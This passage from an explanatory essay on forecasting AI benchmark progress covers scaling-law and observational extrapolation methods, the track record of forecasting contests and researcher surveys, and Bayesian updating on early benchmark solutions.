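Converting a compute estimate into a date requires two more forecasts, one of spending and hardware and one of algorithms, and an error in either changes the predicted date. For example, if the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes five years and a million-fold increase takes ten. If better algorithms also double the value of each unit of compute every year, the equivalent increases take 3.3 and 6.6 years.

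### How the projection held up

Finnveden checked the projection in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks, and on trend in common-sense reasoning and reading. It was below the trend in question answering, filling in missing words and endings, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Its average performance was right on the trend.

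Finnveden pointed out that this success is weaker than it sounds. PaLM came out two years after GPT-3 and its developers claimed to have improved the methods, so it should arguably have beaten a trend that allowed for no such improvement. Google hadn't reported PaLM's loss, so Finnveden had to infer it from the model's size and data, using the same scaling law that underlay the projection. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had also shown that this law underestimated how much data large models should be trained on, so developers could reach a given loss with less compute than he had assumed.

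In May 2023 he switched to the Chinchilla law and added two more models. According to a leak, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Its average score was close to the trend for a model with that much data and that many parameters. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than projected on grade-school science questions, worse on two other benchmarks and as expected on the fourth. Its average was also on trend.

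Finnveden then estimated that reaching an average of 90% would take about ten times more compute, and 95% about 1,000 times more. Going from 90% to 95% would therefore take about a hundred times more compute, so the choice of threshold matters even more than usual. The gap may be partly because he averaged several categories, and only the slowest ones still had much room to improve near the top.

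### The objection to sigmoids

A commenter on the 2023 update objected that sigmoids extrapolate badly and recommended a different formula. It comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. They start from a power law, in which each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the avoidable error, and let the rate change at certain points, or breaks. With one break, the formula is:

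y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The error rate is y, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute. The constant a is the unavoidable error, which remains however much x is scaled, and b sets the overall level. The avoidable error falls with exponent c₀ well before x = d and c₀ + c₁ well after it, and f controls how gradual the change is.

Suppose a is 0, c₀ is 0.1, c₁ is 0.4 and the break is very sharp. If a model with an 80% error rate reaches the break after a hundredfold increase in compute, its error rate falls to 50%. Another hundredfold increase cuts it to 5%, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the data before the break would have predicted 32%. No formula can prevent that mistake if the data stop before the break.

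Caballero and colleagues found that their formula extrapolated best on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the runners-up did so on 14% and 10%. None of the four rival formulas was a plain sigmoid, but one, M4, becomes a sigmoid in the logarithm of x when one of its parameters equals 1. M4 was the runner-up on images and was not the best on any language task. This is only indirect evidence against sigmoids, because M4's extra parameter can make its extrapolations less stable.

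Finnveden replied that his data were much too noisy to draw a line through the last few points. A practical compromise might be to fit a separate power law to the points above about 50% and ignore the rest. As he understood it, the objection is then that how fast models move away from chance is weak evidence of how fast they approach the maximum, which he found plausible. If this is true, even a good fit to early scores can give a badly wrong solution date.

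These methods also usually produce a single curve with no estimate of its error. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes most existing work for this. It gives forecasters a more useful output by estimating a probability distribution over continuations of the curve, including ones with breaks.

### How large the errors are

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated scores to models with ten times more training compute than those he had fitted. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 points for individual tasks. These results suggest that Finnveden was right to look at averages, since errors on separate tasks partly cancel out.

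The effect on the date depends on how high the threshold is. Suppose the forecast for some day is 90% on the first illustrative curve, which has a slope of 1.35 a year. If the true score that day is 84%, the benchmark will be solved about five months late. If it is 72%, the benchmark will be solved 11 months late. If it is 96%, the benchmark was solved nine months earlier.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

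Compute is a poor measure for comparing models from different developers, because some developers get much better models from the same amount of it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses models' existing scores on ordinary benchmarks. It collects results on eight of these benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's series of similar models in different sizes.

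They first used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted averages that reproduce most of the variation in a table. The first component, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. The second step predicts a model's score p on the target benchmark from its three component values:

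logit(p) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Within a model family, the components rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but each family has its own line. This lets the method use models from many developers, including developers that don't publish their training compute.

Ruan and colleagues tested it on four tasks that earlier researchers called emergent, meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. They fitted the equation to weaker models and predicted how well stronger ones would do. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by lowering the cutoff and removing GSM8K from the ordinary benchmarks. The table shows the typical errors, which are the square roots of their published mean squared errors.

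| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024. Four months later they checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the predictions held up well. This is stronger evidence than the table, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that weren't out yet. The method predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from those of weaker models with a typical error of 1.5 points on AgentBench, a test in which models carry out tasks over many steps. The error for GPT-4 was 6 points on AgentBoard, a similar test.

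The method can't give a date on its own, because it predicts a model's score on a hard benchmark from its scores on easier ones, and a model that doesn't exist yet has no scores. Ruan and colleagues warn that it doesn't allow for contamination, and that they hadn't tested it on models that do a lot of computing while they answer. Such models may since have changed how scores on different benchmarks relate to each other. Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those after September 2024. The later group had only four models, so the drop could be due to chance.

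### Two steps from date to score

The intermediate measure can be used to forecast a date if it has its own trend over time. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI systems, used this approach in a 2025 forecast for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The study compared six methods. The one-step methods predict the benchmark score directly from release date or compute. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability and then use it to predict the score. This measure can be the first principal component or an Elo rating, which is calculated from people's choices between two models' answers.

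For example, if the best model's Elo rating rises by 100 points a year, and each point adds 0.02 to the logit of a benchmark score, a score of 30% becomes 76% after a year and 90% after about 18 months. This method can estimate the yearly trend from many models over several years, even when the benchmark is new and few models have been tested on it. But an error in the trend carries over into the predicted score, and the relationship between Elo rating and score may differ for future models. The joint scale of Ho and colleagues, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, could replace the Elo rating.

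Apollo Research's version predicted Elo from release date, then score from Elo. It predicted that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and general-purpose agents with little tuning would reach 54%. Epoch AI puts the record at the end of 2025 at 81%, so the first prediction was six points too high. Some of the forecasters had expected it to be too low, because their method ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer as they answer. In the table of self-reported scores, the record passed 87% in April 2026, three to four months later than predicted.

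The 54% is harder to check because it depends on what counts as little tuning. Scores also depend on the harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports runs on 484 of the 500 tasks in a harness that Epoch upgraded significantly in February 2026, so a trend line that crosses that month combines gains from better models with gains from the better harness.

The forecast also covered Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning. SWE-bench alone isn't enough to tell whether the method is generally too optimistic. According to Epoch AI, people who forecast the 2025 results by judgement overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated it on Cybench.

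### Task length and missing scores

Another possible intermediate measure is the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Timing people on each task is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) avoids most of that work by estimating each task's difficulty based on which models complete it, then converting difficulty into human working time. It estimates that the task length at which leading models succeed half the time doubles about every six months, and that it was between one and two and a half hours for models released in 2025.

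On an illustrative benchmark whose median task takes 16 hours, a model with a two-hour horizon would need three doublings to score about 50%, which would take 18 months if the horizon doubles every six months. If a tenth of the tasks take more than 64 hours, reaching about 90% would take five doublings, or two and a half years. This calculation works only if length is the main thing that makes the tasks hard. It is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every four months, the model would reach about 90% in 20 months.

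*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that nobody has run most models on most benchmarks. Its method, BenchPress, uses a public 84-by-133 table of scores to estimate the missing ones. Two underlying patterns account for most of the variation in the table, so a few of a new model's scores are often enough to estimate the rest.

BenchPress could narrow the interval in which a benchmark was solved by estimating what models released between two tests would have scored. But it is unreliable for a model whose strengths don't resemble those of any other model in the table, and a model that sets a surprising record may well be one of these. It also reproduces any faults in the benchmark. A forecaster should record its estimates as predictions, not as test results.

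### Choosing a probability

When the methods disagree, averaging their probabilities is a reasonable start. Suppose the benchmark that went from 10% to 30% is now a year old. Based on the invented lifetimes, it has a 50% chance of being solved in the next year. On the curve, the score doesn't reach 90% for more than two years, but the scores are noisy and the ceiling is uncertain, so the forecaster might still give it a 10% chance of being solved within a year. Averaging the two equally gives 30%. The curve should get less than half the weight while all the scores are near the level of random guessing, and most of the weight once the record score has passed about 50%.

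## How past predictions of benchmark scores turned out

People have publicly forecast benchmark scores since at least 2021, and many of those forecasts can now be checked against the actual scores. Their errors are probably a better guide to how wide a forecast's range should be than the error bars on a fitted curve, which leave out the chance that the curve is wrong.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 participants forecast the best score any system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something-Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth measures how well a system classifies images from the CIFAR-10 dataset that have been altered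 slightly to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been the right width and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The real chance is somewhat higher, because both benchmarks depend on progress in language models, so forecasts for them are likely to miss in the same direction.

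The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Systems reached roughly the 2025 level three years early. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. According to a 2023 article by Cotra and Kelsey Piper in Planned Obsolescence, MATH's creators had seen accuracy rise very slowly with model size and thought substantial progress would require new algorithms.

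The paper with the 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Until then the record had been about 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high, and nobody would have found out until the next round that the forecasters were just as wrong about the pace of progress. Records on a new benchmark can jump by very large amounts, so the score on a fixed day depends heavily on when people publish.

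Progress on images altered to trick models was slower than expected. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because resistance to such tricks is a safety property, while the other three benchmarks measure capability. But a gap of 3.8 points on one benchmark is weak evidence for a general pattern.

### Were the forecasters just bad at it?

Steinhardt considered several reasons to blame the forecasters. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per participant for each question. Hypermind's interface limited how wide some distributions could be. The participants may also have been more used to forecasting geopolitics than AI.

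He answered partly with a second forecast, for which he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. The group predicted the MATH record in 2026, using software that put no limit on how wide a forecast could be. A system reached 50.3% in 2022, which was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The group would presumably have given a score that high a much smaller chance for 2022.

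Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecasts for the contest, thought the interface mattered more for MMLU than for MATH, where he hadn't used the maximum width. With a better interface he would have put more weight on high MATH scores, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

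Another commenter argued that the forecasters should have been less certain because researchers had tried so few models and methods on MATH. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The commenter thought the forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. It seems right to compare a new benchmark with such cases, since a low first score may only mean that nobody has worked on the problem yet.

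### The second year

The June 2023 records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within the distributions that Steinhardt had registered in July 2022. Metaculus forecasts were similar but slightly higher, and he judged them slightly better than his own.

Hypermind's participants forecast MATH better than Steinhardt did, because their distribution was narrower and still contained the result. The MMLU result was far outside their distribution. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing methods should already give about 74.2%, and they had another month to revise it.

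One participant skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before it was public. Some results that surprise forecasters are therefore already known inside AI laboratories.

*AI forecasting two years in* also ranks the AI experts and superforecasters from a separate 2022 tournament. They had forecast scores for 2024, which was still in the future, so Steinhardt compared their forecasts with Metaculus's newer ones for the same year. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which by their own forecast had a 5% chance of happening. For MMLU, it gave a 50% chance. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU.

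Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the experts', 80.7% against 80%. But his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, and Metaculus gave a 7% chance of a result above 97.5%. So close to the maximum score, the 2.5-point difference halved the chance that the result would exceed the forecast's 95th percentile.

He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking is based on two benchmarks, and for the tournament it uses a forecast in place of a result. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander cites a larger analysis that is less favorable to Metaculus, covering 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple formula based on how often such events had happened before. Its margin was smaller on AI questions (a score difference of 0.88) than on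 all questions (1.25), possibly just because the AI questions were harder.

### Right for the right reasons?

Steinhardt had also written down where he thought improvement on MATH would come from, so he could check his reasons as well as his predicted scores.

| Source of improvement | Forecast in July 2022 | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to pick from many answers than taking the most common one | 8 points, up to 25 | About 10, but broke the contest's rules |
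| Further training on more mathematical text | About 5 points | −1 point |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5 points, up to 10 | 8 points |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4 points, but unlikely to happen | 4 points |
| A larger model | A couple of points, if it happened | 5 points |
| More general training data | Not considered | 2 points |

The estimates that count add up to 18 points, close to the 19.3-point rise from the previous June. They are guesses, because OpenAI had published little about how it built GPT-4, the model used to set the new record.

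The entry for specialised training is negative because the new system had further training on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, against 26 billion for the previous record holder. Steinhardt had forgotten that a new model can set a record despite being worse prepared in one respect. The eight points for reasoning probably came from training the model on its own worked solutions that had reached the correct result. The researchers did this only to tidy up the format of the answers.

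He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points from his list, yet his median forecast was above 69.6%, which implies a gain of more than 19 points. He had also looked at the overall trend, which seems to have helped. A trend includes the effect of past surprises, so extrapolating it allows for improvements that a list leaves out because nobody has thought of them yet.

On MMLU, he had expected general improvements in language models to matter most, and they did. GPT-4 set the record with five examples in the prompt and no further training on the task. He had also expected better step-by-step prompting to help. The technique was publicly available, but the record-setting run didn't use it, so it didn't raise the score.

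### Experts and superforecasters

The separate tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes on four AI questions. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last question concerns a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

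| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters' average probabilities were so low that they should have been quite surprised by four outcomes in a row.

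Part of the gap may come from how closely people followed the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, although a system reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time, and that the experts may have heard about the result sooner. Cotra and Piper point out that both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million. People who expect so little spending will probably expect lower scores too.

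Across the tournament as a whole, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect faster progress in their own fields, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on hydrogen.

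Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so predicting no change would be a poor rule for a new benchmark, but extending the trend is harder to dismiss. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even the medians showed no sign of beating the trend.

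### Five benchmarks in 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, ran a larger survey on progress in 2025. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and some starting scores jumped. These figures come from Epoch AI's analysis of the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

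| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model is given to start with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

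Respondents could choose whether to give an 80% interval. They gave 684 for these benchmarks, and about 557 (81%) contained the result, very close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasts. However, there are only five independent tests here, because everyone who forecast a benchmark was predicting the same result. The share of intervals that contained the OSWorld result may also have been calculated before a correction raised that result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

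The Cybench forecasts were too low for two main reasons, judging by the explanations that a few dozen respondents wrote. Many said the cybersecurity tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, which might suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and invite scrutiny. Laboratories were less reluctant to publish than these respondents expected.

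Respondents argued that the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified suited models trained to reason, that laboratories worked hard to improve their scores on it, and that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly correct and was puzzled that the record stopped at 80.9%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the cause, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10% and, between them, models had solved 87% of the tasks.

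OpenAI's later audit makes faulty tasks a better explanation for why scores fell short of the 88% forecast. The audit implies a rough ceiling of 83.6%. Models have since passed that ceiling, so faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation, but they did make the last few points harder to gain than the shape of the curve suggested.

FrontierMath had the most accurate median, partly by luck. The median was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. One reason the later median was too high is that the 24% score for o3 came from OpenAI, while the final result came from Epoch, whose best score for o3 was about 18.7%. A forecaster who extends a trend from one tester's score to predict another's will include the difference between the testers in the forecast.

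Two of the other results are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and newer models than the one tested might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from rather different tests. Some respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on its tasks, apparently without having checked the maximum.

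Even some of the best forecasters overestimated progress. Cotra came third overall, but she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before o3. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff member Jonas Vollmer came tenth, and his worst forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, where he also expected too much progress. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others but were no more accurate.

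Almost all forecasters did worse on revenue than on benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained it. Good calibration on benchmarks evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on other measures of AI progress.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for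 the end of 2030.

GPT-5.2's score of 33% is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the forecast of 14% amounted to about two. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Going from one problem to five is a big improvement, but with so few problems the score has a standard error of about 12 points.

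In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model could then manage tasks of about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours was 84% of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away.

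AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions cover the whole year, so the forecasts can't be fully compared with the results until the year ends.

### Dates for milestones

Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers go back further and ask about dates. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander compared their median dates with events up to 2023. By his count, six milestones had come early and six late. Only one error fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* by 2023, but it had not.

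The survey's early and late predictions balanced out overall, but the direction of the errors differed by field. Cotra and Piper observe in Planned Obsolescence that progress in language and programming was faster than the researchers had expected, while progress in games and robotics was slower. A forecaster who took the survey as proof that researchers are unbiased would therefore have predicted dates that were too late for the kind of task that most language benchmarks test.

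Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same questions and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median predicted date, eight of them outside the 90% intervals, and none came later. Three of the milestones had already happened by the time of the survey. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. They may have assumed they had misunderstood the question because it asked about something already achieved.

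That explanation doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which was released three months after the survey ended. Three judges decided that it met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The researchers also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order.

Alexander's explanation is that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. If a problem seems hard but not impossible, they might say six years in 2016 and six years again in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky that their usual answers fit the next few years.

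The grading is also somewhat subjective. Alexander marks human-level speech transcription and rebuilding a scene from video as achieved in his table for the first survey but not in his table for the second. Without these two, the 2016 respondents would have had four early milestones instead of six.

The median date for proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, however, moved earlier, from 2066 to 2037. Both dates may turn out to be much too late. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reports that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs checked by software. She called her own forecast on this ambiguous because some people doubted that the agents could write up the results as papers on their own.

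Other surveys show similar movement. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. It gives the 2016 survey's date as 2059, although Alexander's table has 2046. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a later survey of 2,778 researchers, but warns against treating their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. A larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that most of the respondents share.

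Cotra's predictions for 2026 were more accurate. In January she listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. By mid-August AI systems had clearly completed two of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. She thought a third, making a simple visual novel, was probably within reach. They had not clearly completed any of the harder ones. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

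### Size and direction of the errors

Eight of the forecasts above predicted a percentage score about a year ahead: the four from the first round of the Hypermind contest and four from the 2025 survey. The median error was about nine points. Six of the eight forecasts were too low, although the one for FrontierMath was off by less than a point. The forecasts for MATH and Cybench were too low by 20 points or more. An interval that ended 20 points above the median forecast would have excluded the MATH score, and the Cybench score would have been on its edge.

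Errors in points are hard to compare, so the table uses the logit scale from the previous section. It divides the actual gain on that scale by the gain forecasters expected, so 2 means the score rose twice as far as expected. The MMLU figure includes a correction for guessing. Ranges show the effect of using different starting scores.

| Benchmark and period | Actual gain divided by expected gain |
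|---|---|
| MATH, 2021–22 | 3.9 |
| MMLU, 2021–22 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 1.9 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 0.5–0.7 |

On this measure the errors have shrunk and are no longer all in the same direction. The improvement in points is less clear, because the average error fell from 13.5 points in the Hypermind round to 10.1 in the 2025 survey, but the median error rose from about seven to ten.

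Much of the change may also come from who answered. The 2025 respondents followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, while the median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro on the Forecasting Research Institute's broader panel was far too low. The panel's forecast for METR's software tasks may also prove too low, since by May a model had nearly reached the level the median expert expected for the end of the year. A forecaster who starts from a general panel's median should probably raise it, but the same correction would have made the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified worse.

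## How far one solution date should move a forecast

When a benchmark is solved earlier than expected, a forecaster can work out how much faster the field is moving only by estimating how likely such an early date was at each possible speed. A benchmark solved in a quarter of the expected time doesn't by itself show that the field is moving four times as fast.

### Two possible speeds

In the simplest case, progress is either slow or fast. Take an illustrative forecaster who gives slow progress a probability of 70% and fast progress 30%. They think a benchmark has a 10% chance of falling within a year if progress is slow and a 40% chance if it is fast. The likelihood ratio of a solution within the year is 40/10, or 4, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

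new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If a forecaster gives fast progress a 30% probability, the odds are 30:70. Suppose the benchmark has a 40% chance of being solved within the year if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. A solution is then four times as likely under fast progress, so it raises the odds to 120:70, a probability of 63%. The absence of a solution is two-thirds as likely under fast progress (60% against 90%), so it lowers the odds to 20:70, a probability of 22%.

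At the start of the year, the forecaster gives the benchmark a 19% chance of being solved by year's end (30% of 40% plus 70% of 10%). They therefore have a 19% chance of ending the year at 63% and an 81% chance of ending it at 22%, which averages to the 30% they started with. Any consistent forecaster's possible later beliefs must average to their current one, because someone who expects to believe 35% next year should believe 35% now. A forecaster who would shorten their timelines a lot after an unlikely early solution therefore has to lengthen them a little each time a year ends without one.

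A public bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows the same arithmetic. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano proposed that a gold medal should earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, meaning a doubling of the odds that he was the better forecaster, since 16/8 is 2. Without a gold medal, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, since the ratio would be 92/84. AI reached gold level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

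A commenter thought that doubling the odds was far too much and would have multiplied them by 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. Each forecaster had thought about the question for only a few hours, and observers already had other evidence about both of them. The two stated probabilities do give a ratio of 2, but they were only loosely connected to the forecasters' broader views of AI, which people wanted to compare.

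Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.) That takes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as twice as likely if transformative AI comes by 2040 as if it doesn't. He didn't say what he would believe if AI failed to win gold, but it follows from his other numbers that his probability would fall to 23.7%, because 8% of 40 plus 92% of 23.7 is 25.

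Much of the evidence can arrive before a benchmark is solved. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out before the 2025 contest that the baseline was already high. Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, and the best general-purpose models could solve two of six on a similar American contest. Suppose this had raised Christiano's probability of a gold medal to 70%, and nothing else had changed. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have been 35% before the contest, and the medal would have added only five points. Adding the full 15 points when the medal was won would have counted the earlier evidence twice.

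### A range of speeds

Progress can of course have more than two speeds. Let m be the pace multiplier, the speed of progress relative to what the forecaster expected. If E is the expected wait for a solution and A the actual wait, then:

ln(E / A) = ln m + noise

The noise covers everything other than the general pace of progress that could make this benchmark be solved early or late. On a log scale, "twice as fast" and "half as fast" are equally large errors in opposite directions.

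Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about ln m follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise follows another with mean 0 and variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two probabilities, so the most probable value of ln m is the one that minimises

(ln m)² / τ² + (ln(E / A) − ln m)² / σ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer, which for normal distributions is also the mean:

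estimated ln m = τ² / (τ² + σ²) × ln(E / A)

The fraction is the share of the surprise that the forecaster should attribute to the pace of progress.

Suppose a forecaster expected a benchmark to take eight years to solve, and it took two. They had set τ at ln 2, giving about a two-thirds chance that the pace would be between half and double what they expected. They had set σ at ln 3, so even if they had known the pace exactly, they would have given only a two-thirds chance that the wait would be between a third of and three times the expected wait.

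- ln(8/2) is 1.39.
- τ² is 0.48 and σ² is 1.21, so the fraction is 0.48/1.69, or 28%.
- 28% of 1.39 is 0.39, and e to the power 0.39 is about 1.5.

The benchmark was solved four times as fast as the forecaster expected, but the estimated pace of overall progress rises to about 1.5 times the expected pace. The remaining factor of 2.7 is specific to this benchmark and shouldn't affect other forecasts. A milestone that seemed six years away is now about four years away, whereas a fourfold pace would have made it 18 months.

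The new estimate is still very uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.9, and the probability that progress is faster than expected has risen only from 50% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on σ. The table keeps the same waits and the same τ.

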